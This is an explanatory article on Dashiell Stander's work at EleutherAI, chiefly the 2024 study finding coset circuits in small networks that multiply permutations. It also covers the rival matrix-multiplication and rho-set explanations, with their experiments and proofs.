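# Dashiell Stander: career and interpretability research at EleutherAI

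## Who is Dashiell Stander, and what is known of their career?

Dashiell Stander is a machine learning researcher who has published with EleutherAI as an affiliation. EleutherAI is a non-profit AI research institute that grew out of a public Discord community and works with many volunteers. Stander is the first author of *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024), which studies how a small neural network multiplies permutations. Qinan Yu, Honglu Fan and Stella Biderman are co-authors. ML Anthology's page *Stander, Dashiell* lists two other publications, one on generating images from text (2022) and one on openly licensed training data for language models (2025). Stander has also contributed code to GPT-NeoX, EleutherAI's library for training large language models.

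The 2024 study is in mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to work out, step by step, the computation a trained neural network performs. Training produces that computation by adjusting a large set of numbers until the network gives good answers, so it comes with no written explanation. Some older methods, such as saliency maps, mark which parts of an input most influenced an output. Mechanistic researchers study the steps in between by looking for circuits, small parts of a network whose neurons together carry out an identifiable task. Ideally, they also test by experiment whether the network depends on those circuits. By the time of the 2024 study, as Stander and colleagues noted, researchers had analyzed several small "toy" networks from end to end and found some circuits in real-world models, while other work had begun to show how networks can be hard to analyze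 with the usual methods.

### How EleutherAI works

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started EleutherAI in July 2020 as a Discord server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model, in the open. It incorporated as a non-profit in early 2023. Today it has 15 staff, some of them part-time, who work with about twelve regular volunteers and outside collaborators. EleutherAI's *Building the Global Research Community* reports more than 200 monthly active members and more than 150 community researchers in the wider community.

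Members still discuss research and coordinate projects mainly on the public Discord server, which does not strongly distinguish between employees, volunteers and collaborators from other institutions. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, described the approach as doing research entirely in public, so that anyone can watch and contribute at every stage. In a retrospective on its second year, EleutherAI called itself, among other things, a stepping stone for its members.

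An EleutherAI byline is good evidence that Stander took part in the community's research, but not that Stander held a paid post there. People who work or study elsewhere also list EleutherAI as an affiliation on their papers. Biderman listed both EleutherAI and the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton on the 2022 image paper, and Yu and Fan each listed EleutherAI and a university on the permutation study. Stander's first paper under the affiliation also predates the non-profit.

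### Steering an image generator with text

Stander's earliest listed publication is *VQGAN-CLIP* (Crowson, Biderman and colleagues, 2022), which appeared at the European Conference on Computer Vision. Stander is the fourth of seven authors. The method had been public since April 2021, and many people were using it before there was a paper on it.

VQGAN-CLIP joins two existing models. CLIP, from OpenAI, converts a text or an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that a picture and a fitting caption end up close together. VQGAN is an image generator: it decodes a compact set of numbers, the latent vector, into a picture. It takes no instructions in words. The method uses CLIP's judgement of fit to supply them:

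1. The user enters a text prompt, and the program starts from an image of random noise.
2. CLIP embeds the prompt and the current image, and the program measures the squared spherical distance between the two embeddings. This distance is the loss, the quantity to bring down.
3. The program works backwards through CLIP and the generator to find how a small change in each number of the latent vector would change the loss, and shifts the vector in the direction that lowers it.
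4. VQGAN decodes the new vector into a new image, and the cycle repeats, 400 times in the paper's experiments.

The method needs no new training because it changes only the latent vector and keeps both models' weights fixed. To edit an existing picture, the user starts from that picture instead of noise and leaves everything else the same.

Two additions make the results usable. A loss computed on a single image is erratic, so the program makes many altered copies of the candidate (random crops, flips, colour shifts, added noise) and averages over them. The second addition came from Daniel Kornis, one of the co-authors, and is a penalty on large values in the latent vector:

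Loss = L_CLIP + α · (1/N) · Σ zᵢ²

Here L_CLIP is the averaged distance, the zᵢ are the N numbers in the latent vector, and α sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty pushes codes that carry little information towards zero, and Crowson and colleagues found that it reduced patches of unwanted texture.

The team compared VQGAN-CLIP with other methods by asking people to rate, from 1 to 5, how well images matched their prompts. Over twelve prompts, VQGAN-CLIP averaged 4.6. A version of OpenAI's GLIDE model guided by CLIP averaged 3.3, the independent model minDALL-E 2.7, and a GLIDE version without CLIP 2.3. The team gave the competitors an advantage by showing the best of five images from each of them but only the first attempt from VQGAN-CLIP. But the team also chose the prompts, and the competitors were small. OpenAI had refused access to the full DALL-E and GLIDE models, which reportedly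 have 12 billion and 5 billion parameters, so the test used released models with 1.3 billion parameters or fewer. The ratings are convincing for those models, but the test doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the method outperforms DALL-E itself.

VQGAN-CLIP saves on training but generates images more slowly. On a V100 graphics processor, it needed about 188 seconds per image, compared with 16 for minDALL-E and 10 for the released version of GLIDE. But minDALL-E had taken 792 processor-hours to train and GLIDE roughly 19,200, and VQGAN-CLIP ran on hardware that anyone could use through a free Google account. Commercial websites adopted it, and their users had run it more than 10 million times, according to the paper.

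Stander played a supporting role in this work. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Katherine Crowson had the idea and led the development, Biderman led the experiments and the writing, and Stander "assisted with generative experiments and the writing of the paper". Eric Hallahan's entry has the same wording.

### Code for GPT-NeoX

GPT-NeoX is EleutherAI's library for training language models too large for the memory of a single graphics processor, which it does by dividing them among many. It is built on two earlier libraries, Megatron and DeepSpeed. Stander seems to have joined the work after its first release. The citation for version 0.0.1, Andonian, Biderman and colleagues (2021), *GPT-NeoX*, lists fifteen people, not including Stander. The citation file for version 2.0.0, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *gpt-neox*, an index page for the code repository, lists 21, and Stander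 is one of the six additions. That file still gives a release date of August 2021, probably left over from the earlier version, so it does not help establish when Stander began.

Ecosyste.ms also counts commits, which are saved changes to a program's code. Stander made 32 of the library's 1,885, or under 2 per cent. That ties Stander's account with one other for ninth place among the 130 contributing accounts. Biderman made 395, while at least 100 accounts made seven or fewer. A commit can be a one-line correction or a whole new component, so the count is a better guide to how regularly someone contributed than to how much their work mattered.

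The best-known model to come out of the library has 20 billion parameters and was for a time the largest open-source language model in the world. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) presented it in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, but Stander is not among the paper's 17 authors.

In June 2024, Stander's GitHub profile had no biography and two pinned projects. One was GPT-NeoX, but users choose their own pins, so this is not evidence of any contribution beyond those in the commit history. The other was Stander's own implementation of the block-recurrent transformer, a language-model design that other researchers had published in 2022.

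### The turn to interpretability

The permutation study came out as a preprint in December 2023 and appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. It is Stander's first publication on interpretability listed in ML Anthology. Stander must have moved to the subject some time before the preprint came out, since the research had to be done first.

Stander's role also changed with this paper. According to its list of contributions, Stander worked on most stages of the project, writing the training code, making the first analyses, finding the mechanism that the paper proposes, and designing and running experiments to test it. Stander also worked on the mathematics and the text. CoreWeave, a cloud-computing company, donated the computing power, as it had for many of the VQGAN-CLIP experiments.

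Qinan Yu, one of the three co-authors, was then at both Brown University and EleutherAI. Yu ran training jobs, did most of the analysis of the larger of the two permutation groups, and designed and ran experiments that remove or exchange parts of the network. Honglu Fan, another co-author, was then at both the University of Geneva and EleutherAI, and derived formal properties of the proposed mechanism. By June 2025, Fan listed EleutherAI and poolside, an AI company, as affiliations on papers.

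Biderman helped to define the problem and plan the core experiments, and advised on interpreting the results. She is Stander's only co-author on all three of his listed papers. She is EleutherAI's executive director and, while in that post, was for a time also lead scientist at Booz Allen Hamilton, according to Weights & Biases' podcast page, *Stella Biderman*. According to Mozilla's profile, *Stella Biderman*, she worked on several open models, including GPT-NeoX-20B and VQGAN-CLIP, and on Pythia, a family of language models released with more than 140 checkpoints (saved intermediate states) so that outsiders can study how training proceeds.

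### Exam questions and open training data

Stander's name next appears in January 2025, among the dataset contributors to Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions from dozens of academic subjects, with an emphasis on mathematics. The identification rests on the name, which is unusual; Fan is also on the list. The organisers, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, first tested each submission on leading language models and rejected it if the models could answer it. Reviewers with graduate-level training then commented on the remaining questions, and organisers and expert reviewers made the final selection. The organisers offered co-authorship to everyone with an accepted question, so Stander's listing means that at least one of their questions was accepted. The benchmark later appeared in *Nature* as *A benchmark of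 expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

A contribution of this kind can be quite small, and it need not have involved EleutherAI. The Common Pile, which followed in June 2025, is much closer to the institute's central work. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) presents about eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text for training language models. It later appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences.

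Developers usually train models on text from the web, much of which is under copyright, and this has led to lawsuits against them. EleutherAI's earlier dataset, the Pile, had drawn takedown requests under US copyright law. The Common Pile was a test of whether developers can train a good model without such text. Its 30 sources include research papers, code, court decisions, patents, old books and transcribed videos. To count as open, a licence had to let anyone use, change and share the text for any purpose, which ruled out licences for non-commercial use only. The team also left out several existing collections to try to avoid "license laundering", where someone republishes a work under a licence they had no right to give. It conceded that some mislabelled text had probably got through.

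Kandpal and colleagues first trained identical small models on different datasets. The model trained on a filtered version of the Common Pile beat those trained on three other openly licensed collections on every benchmark, but the model trained on FineWeb, a dataset of ordinary web text, did best on most of them. The team then trained two larger models with 7 billion parameters each. The first, trained on one trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), beat older models of similar size and training budget on more than half of the benchmarks, with its best results in programming and academic knowledge. It was weaker on some tests of common sense, perhaps because hobby sites and personal blogs are scarce in openly licensed text. The answer to the team's question was yes, at the scale of models from 2023 and early 2024. Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model of about the same size trained on 36 trillion tokens,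 did better on most tests.

Stander is one of 27 authors, nine of whom gave EleutherAI as an affiliation. Stander's place in the middle of the list does not show whether they collected data, wrote filters or trained models, so it is not a basis for crediting them with any particular part of the dataset.

### Education and present position

No source found so far gives Stander's education, earlier jobs or route into EleutherAI.

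Stander's current position is also unclear. Their latest dated affiliation is in the Common Pile paper of June 2025, which lists them under EleutherAI alone. EleutherAI's *Staff* page did not list Stander as of 2 December 2026, but this does not indicate that they have left, because there is no evidence that they were ever on the staff. The page has no section for volunteers or outside collaborators, and it names only 13 people, while the institute reports 15 staff elsewhere.

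## What did Stander and colleagues find inside a network that multiplies permutations?

Stander and colleagues trained small networks to multiply permutations and found that nearly every neuron tests whether the answer belongs to a particular set of permutations, known as a coset. Each test narrows the answer only a little, but a few dozen together leave a single permutation. The team named this mechanism the coset circuit.

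### Grokking

The team chose this task partly because networks "grok" it, meaning they first memorise their training examples and only much later generalise to unseen ones. Power and colleagues first reported and named this pattern in 2022. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, followed the permutation study's setup and measured the delay. All 20 of their runs had memorised every training example by step 390, but accuracy on unseen examples stayed at chance for tens of thousands of steps. The median run reached 95 per cent accuracy on unseen examples at step 64,050, the fastest at 27,600 and the slowest at 160,500.

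A network that answers unseen examples correctly must have learned some general rule. Stander and colleagues looked for that rule only in networks that had fully grokked the task, with perfect accuracy on the test examples.

### Permutations, subgroups and cosets

A permutation of five objects can be written as a reordering of the numbers 1 to 5. The permutation 2 5 1 4 3, for example, sends 1 to 2, 2 to 5, 3 to 1, 4 to itself and 5 to 3. The 120 permutations of five objects form the symmetric group S5, and the 720 permutations of six objects form S6.

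Multiplying two permutations means applying one and then the other. In the study's convention, the left permutation acts first. *A Stochastic--Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking* (2026) uses the same convention and gives an example with f = 2 5 1 4 3 and g = 3 1 5 2 4. Since f sends 1 to 2 and g sends 2 to 1, the product fg sends 1 to 1. Repeating these steps for the other four numbers gives fg = 1 4 3 2 5. The order matters, since the reverse product, gf, is 1 2 3 5 4.

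A subgroup is a subset of a group that is closed under the group's multiplication and inverses. Six of the 24 permutations of four objects leave the fourth object in place. Doing two of these in a row, or undoing one, also leaves it in place, so the six form a subgroup.

Multiplying every element of a subgroup by one fixed element gives a coset. For example, 4 2 3 1 swaps 1 and 4. Multiplying the subgroup's six permutations by it on the left gives a left coset, the six permutations that send 1 to 4. Multiplying on the right gives a right coset, the six that send 4 to 1. A subgroup's left cosets divide the whole group into equal blocks that don't overlap, and so do its right cosets.

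The coset circuit depends on a relation between two subgroups of S5. H1 contains the 24 permutations that leave 1 in place, and H5 contains the 24 that leave 5 in place. They are conjugate, which here means that swapping the labels 1 and 5 turns one into the other. The right cosets of H1 group all 120 permutations by where they send 1, and the left cosets of H5 group them by which number they send to 5. The permutations that send 1 to 5 therefore form both a right coset of H1 and a left coset of H5.

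### The network

The network takes two permutations, scores every possible product, and outputs the one with the highest score. The team copied the design from Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) but disputes their explanation of the same networks. For S5, the team trained the network on a random 40 per cent of the 14,400 pairs of permutations. The network receives each permutation only as one of 120 arbitrary labels, so it has to learn the group's structure from the correct answers.

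It computes its scores in four steps:

1. Two embedding tables, one for the left input and one for the right, convert the two labels into lists of numbers.
2. Each neuron in the hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers from both lists. The result is its pre-activation.
3. A function called ReLU turns negative pre-activations into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.
4. The output layer multiplies each neuron's value by a separate weight for every possible product and adds up the results.

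Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, condense this into one formula:

Score(z) = b(z) + Σᵢ uᵢ(z) · ReLU[Lᵢ(x) + Rᵢ(y)]

Here x and y are the inputs, z is a possible product, and i runs over the neurons. Lᵢ(x) is the left input's contribution to neuron i, Rᵢ(y) is the right input's, and uᵢ(z) is the neuron's output weight for z. The first term, b(z), is a fixed adjustment called a bias. Wu and colleagues point out that the coset explanation omits it.

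The formula makes these networks unusually easy to inspect. In an S5 network, a neuron's left values, right values and output weights describe it completely, and each is a list of 120 numbers. The smallest S5 networks have only 128 neurons in the hidden layer.

### One neuron in full

The study's worked example is a neuron that tests whether the product sends 1 to 5. Suppose the left permutation sends 1 to j, and the right permutation sends i to 5. The product takes 1 to j and then to wherever the right permutation sends j, so it sends 1 to 5 exactly when i = j.

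The neuron's values are L = 6 − 2j and R = 2i − 6, so its pre-activation is:

L + R = 2(i − j)

This is zero exactly when the product sends 1 to 5. L depends only on where the left permutation sends 1, so it is constant on each right coset of H1. R depends only on which number the right permutation sends to 5, so it is constant on each left coset of H5. The permutations f and g from above show what can happen:

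| Left, right | j | i | L | R | L + R | After ReLU | Product sends 1 to 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f, f | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| f, g | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | No |
| g, f | 3 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 | No |

In the last row, the pre-activation is negative, so ReLU turns it into zero, which is also the output for a "yes". A positive output therefore rules out the coset, but a zero does not confirm it. Of the 25 combinations of i and j, five give a pre-activation of zero, ten a positive one and ten a negative one, so the neuron misses half of the cases in which the answer is "no".

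A second neuron with opposite signs has the pre-activation 2(j − i) and catches the cases the first one misses. Together, the two neurons give 2|i − j|, which is zero only if the product sends 1 to 5.

The test determines only whether the product sends 1 to 5. If i and j differ, the product can be any of the 96 permutations that do not send 1 to 5, and knowing the two cosets does not narrow them down.

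### From 25 tests to one answer

There are 25 tests of this kind, one for each pair of numbers from 1 to 5. One checks whether the product sends 1 to 1, another whether it sends 1 to 2, and so on. For each starting number, the test that matches the product gives zero and the other four give positive values, so the five zeros identify the permutation. If the product is 1 4 3 2 5, the zeros come from the tests for 1 to 1, 2 to 4, 3 to 3, 4 to 2 and 5 to 5.

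The output layer can identify the correct product without reading off the zeros one by one. When a neuron fires, its output weights lower the scores of all permutations in its coset and raise the others. The correct product is in none of the firing neurons' cosets. Every other permutation differs from it in at least two places, so at least two tests lower that permutation's score, and the correct product has the highest score.

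In trained networks, Stander and colleagues found between one and 15 neurons for a single test, with a median of around four. The extra neurons compensate for the cases that each one loses to ReLU. Neurons for the same coset also act on the scores in much the same way. Their output weights had an average correlation of 0.81, compared with about zero for neurons in general.

The networks also used other subgroups. Every network had at least a few neurons for the subgroups that leave one number in place, and networks that relied mainly on one type of subgroup usually relied on this type. Many used a mixture of subgroups, often with only one or two neurons for some of them. Some S6 networks used "exceptional" copies of S5, which do not come from leaving one of the six numbers in place.

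The simplest case is the sign circuit. A permutation is even or odd depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps. The even permutations form a subgroup, A5, and the odd ones are its only other coset. A product is even if both inputs are even or both are odd. One sign neuron has a left value of +x for odd permutations and −x for even ones, and right values with the signs reversed. The values cancel if the product is even. They sum to 2x if only the left permutation is odd and to −2x if only the right one is, and ReLU sets the negative sum to zero, as before.

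Every network had a few sign neurons, which detect whether a permutation is even or odd, but this can only halve the number of possible answers. Jeong and colleagues found that learning this distinction takes up much of the delay before grokking. At step 10,000, 96 per cent of the group-related part of their networks' scores depended only on whether permutations were even or odd. This information alone cannot raise accuracy above one in 60. The component that the main coset circuit uses became larger than the sign component only near the end of the delay, and it became dominant in all 20 runs.

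### How the pattern came to light

Stander and colleagues began with a method related to the ordinary Fourier transform, which splits a signal into pure frequencies. For a group, irreducible representations take the place of frequencies. These are ways of writing the group's elements as matrices that cannot be split into smaller independent ones. The researchers found that individual neurons concentrate on a single irreducible representation, but this did not show how the network computes a product.

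After many failed attempts, the team found a key clue in a histogram of one neuron's pre-activations, which showed that permutations in the same coset had almost the same value. The first subgroup the team noticed was F20, which has 20 elements and therefore six cosets in S5.

To see how common the pattern was, the team measured how much a neuron's values vary within the cosets of a subgroup H:

C_H(f) = Σ Var(f within each coset of H) / Var(f over the whole group)

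Here f stands for the neuron's values. If they are constant within each coset, the score is 0. S5 has 156 subgroups and S6 has 1,455, so the team could test every subgroup on each neuron and keep the one with the lowest score. In 128 S5 models and 100 S6 models, more than 99.2 per cent of neurons scored below 1.

Stander and colleagues treat a score of 1 as the point at which sorting permutations into cosets no longer reduces the variance. That would be correct if the formula averaged the variances over the cosets, but the printed formula adds them. For example, the left values of the worked neuron score 0 on the right cosets of H1, as they should. Where a permutation sends 1 does not depend on whether it is even or odd, so the variance within each of the two cosets of A5 equals the variance over the whole group, and the score for no reduction is 2. For F20, which has six cosets, it is 6.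 The reported score for F20 is 2.96, which would be impossible with an average because it never exceeds 1.

The mistake makes the result look weaker than it is. To score below 1, a neuron's average variance within cosets must be less than half the total if there are two cosets, and less than a sixth if there are six. The 99.2 per cent figure is therefore good evidence that cosets matter to almost all neurons, but it does not show that the neurons' values are as neat as those in the worked example. A neuron with a score just below 1 on A5 could have nearly half of its variance left within the cosets.

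### Removing and altering parts of the network

A pattern in the weights might be a by-product of some other mechanism, so the team also tested whether the networks depend on it. One method was ablation, which means removing part of a network to see whether it performs worse. When the team removed the neurons outside the coset circuits, 126 of 128 models kept their accuracy, so the coset neurons were enough on their own in those models. This may have been an easy test to pass, because the team removed fewer than one neuron in 100 if it used the same cutoff as before.

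The preprint also reports the opposite test, but it selects neurons differently, taking those with more than 90 per cent of their concentration on one irreducible representation. Removing these neurons cut accuracy to 8 per cent in S5 and 4 per cent in S6. Keeping only these neurons gave 98.2 per cent accuracy over 107 S5 runs and 100 per cent over 24 S6 runs. The networks clearly depend on these neurons, but the rival explanation also predicts such concentration, so the test does not favour the coset explanation over it.

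The team's other experiments aimed at the mechanism itself. They altered one property of the network at a time and compared the result with what the coset explanation predicts. These are the averages over 128 S5 models, where a lower loss means that the network gives more weight to the correct answer:

| Change | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Left and right embeddings swapped | 1% | 4.76 |
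| Sign of left values flipped | 0% | 22.39 |
| Sign of right values flipped | 0% | 22.36 |
| Both signs flipped | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Absolute value in place of ReLU | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Random noise, average 0 | 97.8% | 0.0017 |
| Random noise, average +1 | 88% | 0.029 |
| Random noise, average −1 | 98% | 0.0021 |

Swapping the left and right embeddings made the networks no more accurate than guessing. With 120 possible answers, a guess is right 0.8 per cent of the time, and giving every answer equal weight produces a loss of about 4.79. The coset explanation predicts this failure, because the left embedding stores membership of right cosets and the right embedding stores membership of left cosets. However, almost any network with two separately trained embeddings would probably fail too, so this result is weak evidence for the coset explanation.

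The sign flips are a more specific test. Flipping both signs turns L + R into −(L + R), which is zero in exactly the same cases. The two neurons of a pair exchange roles, and accuracy stays perfect. Flipping only the left sign changes the worked neuron's pre-activation to 2(i + j) − 12. This is zero when i + j = 6, not when i = j, so the neuron can now fire when the product sends 1 to 5 and count against the correct answer. With this flip, the networks did worse than guessing, and their high loss shows that they assigned high probability to wrong answers.

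The absolute value function makes negative numbers positive, whereas ReLU sets them to zero. In the coset explanation, ReLU is a handicap because it makes each neuron miss half of the "no" cases. With the absolute value, the neuron in the worked example gives 2|i − j| without a partner. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value in the trained network cut the loss by a factor of about five million. This is the most impressive of the results, because such a change could easily have ruined the network.

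The noise experiments tested whether zero has a special role. As the explanation predicts, noise that pushed pre-activations upwards did more damage than noise that pushed them downwards. Upward noise makes neurons fire when they should stay at zero, and each false signal counts against the correct product. When downward noise silences neurons that should fire, others for the same coset can make up for the loss.

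The coset explanation passed all of these tests, including some it could easily have failed. But Wu and colleagues later made the same changes to a network that the explanation cannot fit and saw results in the same direction, so the tests are weaker support for the explanation than they first appear.

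## Has the coset explanation held up, and what do its authors conclude about interpretability?

The main observation behind the coset explanation has held up, but the claim to have explained the networks completely has not. Wu and colleagues confirmed that neurons take nearly constant values on cosets. They also found that this does not explain how the neurons work together, and that the earlier explanation that Stander's team had rejected was partly right.

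### The earlier explanation

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained the same kind of network and concluded that it multiplies matrices. Their account relies on irreducible representations, or irreps, which Stander's team also used in its first analyses. An irrep ρ assigns a matrix to every element of a group so that ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy), meaning that multiplying the matrices for x and y gives the matrix for xy.

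S5 has seven irreps. The sign irrep assigns +1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones. The "standard" irrep uses 4 × 4 matrices, which come from writing each permutation as a 5 × 5 matrix, with a 1 marking where each number goes, and removing the part that is the same for every permutation.

Chughtai and colleagues called their proposed algorithm Group Composition via Representations (GCR). It has three steps:

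1. The embeddings turn the inputs x and y into the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y).
2. The hidden layer multiplies these to get ρ(xy).
3. For each possible product z, the output layer combines ρ(xy) with ρ(z⁻¹), the matrix of z's inverse, and takes the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of their product as the score.

Score(z) = tr[ρ(x)ρ(y)ρ(z⁻¹)] = tr[ρ(xyz⁻¹)]

The trace is highest for the permutation that leaves everything in place, and xyz⁻¹ is that permutation when z = xy. For the standard irrep, the trace is the number of places in which xy and z agree, minus one. If xy is 1 4 3 2 5, the correct answer scores 4, while 1 2 3 5 4 agrees with it in two places and scores 1.

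GCR would solve the task, and both teams accept this. They disagree about whether the networks use it.

### The evidence for matrix multiplication

Chughtai and colleagues first analyzed a single S5 network in detail. Of its 128 neurons, seven handled the sign irrep, 119 handled the standard irrep and two never fired. The team gave four kinds of evidence that the network was running GCR, and Stander and colleagues replied to each.

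The network's scores had a correlation of 0.51 with the traces of the sign irrep and 0.77 with those of the standard irrep. Together, the traces explained 84.8 per cent of the variance. Stander and colleagues also found such correlations, but they argue that the network is in effect counting how many cosets xy and z share. For the cosets in the worked example, the two descriptions are equivalent, because two permutations share one such coset for each place in which they agree, so the count is always the standard trace plus one. We therefore can't tell from the scores which mechanism produced them.

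The embedding tables could have varied in 120 independent directions but used only 17, which matched the entries of the sign and standard matrices. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the embeddings are a lookup table of matrices. Stander and colleagues also saw weights concentrate on particular irreps, but they found no stored matrices except for the sign irrep. They attribute the concentration to cosets, which is plausible because a neuron whose value depends only on where a permutation sends 1 is a weighted sum of entries of the standard matrices, plus a constant.

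Chughtai and colleagues recovered the product's matrix in the standard irrep almost perfectly from the outputs of the hidden-layer neurons. When they removed the directions for this matrix, the loss rose from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55. Removing the directions for the separate inputs made no difference, although those directions accounted for 77 per cent of the variance in the standard neurons and the product directions accounted for only 11 per cent. Stander and colleagues found no evidence of matrix multiplication except in the sign irrep, where the matrices are single numbers.

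The recovered matrices show that the hidden layer contains information about the product, but the 25 coset tests would supply the same information, since their results fill in the 5 × 5 table underlying the standard irrep. Showing that the network multiplies matrices would require explaining how ReLU performs the multiplication, which Chughtai and colleagues did only for one-dimensional irreps.

When Chughtai and colleagues replaced the neurons' outputs with exact matrix entries, the loss fell by 70 per cent. When they removed the predicted pattern from the scores, the loss rose to 7.60, worse than giving every answer equal weight. Stander and colleagues did not repeat all of these tests, but the results of their own ablations fit both explanations.

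This evidence neither favours matrix multiplication over cosets nor rules it out, so Stander and colleagues also looked for findings that GCR could not explain.

### The evidence against it

The most direct finding is the coset pattern, since GCR doesn't require a neuron to take only a few distinct values. The two explanations also sort neurons differently, because S5 has far more subgroups than irreps. For example, neurons for the subgroup of pentagon symmetries concentrated on one irrep in some runs and on a different one in others. Under GCR, these would be different circuits, although they behave identically.

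Stander and colleagues also point to the high correlation between the output weights of neurons on the same coset, which averaged 81.4 per cent. The correlation was −0.2 per cent for neurons whose subgroups were only conjugate, such as H1 and H2, even though these often share an irrep. The team concluded that the network treats cosets, but not irreps, as units. The high correlation is good evidence for this because GCR gives no reason for neurons to form such similar groups. The low correlation is weaker evidence because different entries of an irrep's matrices are uncorrelated, so neurons that handled different entries would have uncorrelated output weights under GCR as well.

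The last finding was that the loss fell when the team replaced ReLU with the absolute value. Wu and colleagues later found a simpler explanation. ReLU(v) equals v/2 + |v|/2, and in their account the v/2 terms cancel when all the neurons are added up. Using |v| instead therefore roughly doubles the neurons' contribution to the scores, which makes a network that is already right more confident and lowers its loss. Doubling all the scores would reduce the loss from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹² or less, so the measured 3.7 × 10⁻¹³ needs no special explanation.

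Stander and colleagues thanked two members of the other team: Bilal Chughtai, for discussions throughout the project, and Neel Nanda, for telling them to "not hold back for fear of offending" him.

### What both explanations missed

Wu and colleagues trained 100 new S5 networks and found that both teams had described real properties of the neurons. Each neuron was built from a single irrep, as Chughtai and colleagues had reported, and was also constant on cosets. But neither property explains how the neurons combine to give the right answer.

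They object that GCR treats the ReLU step as a black box. Their main objection to the coset explanation is that it leaves too much unspecified. Many choices of left and right values cancel when the product is in the coset, but some also nearly cancel when it is not, and a network with those values would perform badly. The explanation does not cover how a network finds good values, and it includes little about the output weights. It also does not account for why each neuron uses only one irrep, since a function that is constant on cosets can mix several.

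The missing structure is what Wu and colleagues call a ρ-set, a small set of vectors that an irrep's matrices only permute. For the standard irrep, it consists of five evenly spaced vectors, one for each number being permuted.

The neuron in the worked example fits this pattern. It assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the numbers 1 to 5. If the left permutation sends 1 to j and the right permutation sends i to 5, the neuron subtracts the value of i from the value of j. Wu and colleagues found that, in the networks their account fits, the neurons for all 25 tests share one set of values, a₁ to a₅. The scores from these neurons then reduce, up to scale, to:

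Score(z) = constant − Σⱼ ReLU[aⱼ − a_π(j)]

π is the permutation you get by undoing x, applying z and then undoing y. If z is the correct product, π leaves every number in place and every term in the sum is zero. If z is wrong and the five values are all different, π sends at least one number to a number with a lower value, and the score drops. With the values above, a π that swaps 1 and 2 lowers the score by two points.

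The score depends only on π, so the network handles every pair of inputs equally well. Each neuron adds one number from the left input to one from the right rather than multiplying matrices, which makes the new account closer to the coset explanation than to GCR.

It also solves a puzzle that Chughtai and colleagues had left open. In 50 runs on S5, networks learned the standard irrep much more often than another irrep whose matrices are the same size. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the standard irrep but ten for the other. A full circuit needs a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors, so it takes at least 25 neurons for the standard irrep and 100 for the other.

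### Testing explanations with proofs

Wu and colleagues tested their account by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. A program first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates the margin by which the correct answer's score exceeds the others. It then works out how far the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. If the margin is larger than that difference, the real network must also be right. A good explanation should make this proof faster than trying every pair of inputs.

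Trying every pair took 2.2 seconds on average and showed that the networks were 100 per cent accurate. The ρ-set proofs took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4 per cent. The guaranteed accuracy was near 100 per cent for about half of the networks and zero for most of the rest. In 45 of the 100 networks, the team found departures from its account, such as missing pairs or values that differed between neurons. It found such departures in 48 per cent of the networks for S4 and 78 per cent of those for A5, the group of even permutations of five objects.

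The coset explanation gave a guarantee of zero for every network. This shows that it is incomplete, but not that it is wrong. The program had to assume the worst case for everything the explanation doesn't specify, and Wu and colleagues concede that some of their assumptions may have been stricter than necessary. The timings also make the ρ-set account look slightly better than it should, because they exclude the work of finding the vectors in each network.

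Proofs of this kind are most useful when they succeed. They strongly supported the ρ-set account for about half of the networks and showed its authors which networks they did not yet understand. The paper leaves open how those networks reach full accuracy.

### Later theory and other groups

More recent work by He, Wang and colleagues (2026) gives a reason for neurons to settle on one irrep. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, they proved that in a simplified model of training, for any finite group, every neuron ends up with a single irrep (and its complex conjugate, if different) with probability one. Each neuron's weights also take a simple form. For the standard irrep, two lists of four numbers replace a table of 16. Wu and colleagues had observed the same form in trained networks.

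Unlike the networks in the dispute, the model squares the pre-activations instead of applying ReLU, and it trains on every pair of inputs. The theorem uses an approximation that holds while the scores are small, and it does not imply that neurons are constant on cosets. A neuron of this form is constant on the cosets of a subgroup if one of its two lists is a vector that the subgroup's matrices leave unchanged, but the theorem does not require this.

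Other researchers have looked for cosets in different groups. The hardest case is addition modulo a prime number, where there are no useful subgroups and so no useful cosets. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proposed "approximate cosets" for this case in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. In addition modulo 66, a neuron with the value cos(2π · 11a/66) depends only on the remainder when a is divided by 6, so it is constant on six exact cosets. Modulo 67, the corresponding neuron has no exact cosets. It still responds most strongly to a set of numbers that are close together when counting around the circle in steps of 6, and this set is the approximate coset.

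The team trained perceptrons and transformers with one to four layers and found that this description fitted all of them. The paper presents the result as support for a common algorithm across very different groups. But its definition allows an approximate coset to be a run of steps of any length, a much weaker requirement than the one Stander and colleagues tested. The paper also says that the permutation study refuted the claim that GCR is universal. That goes too far, because Wu and colleagues' results support half of each explanation.

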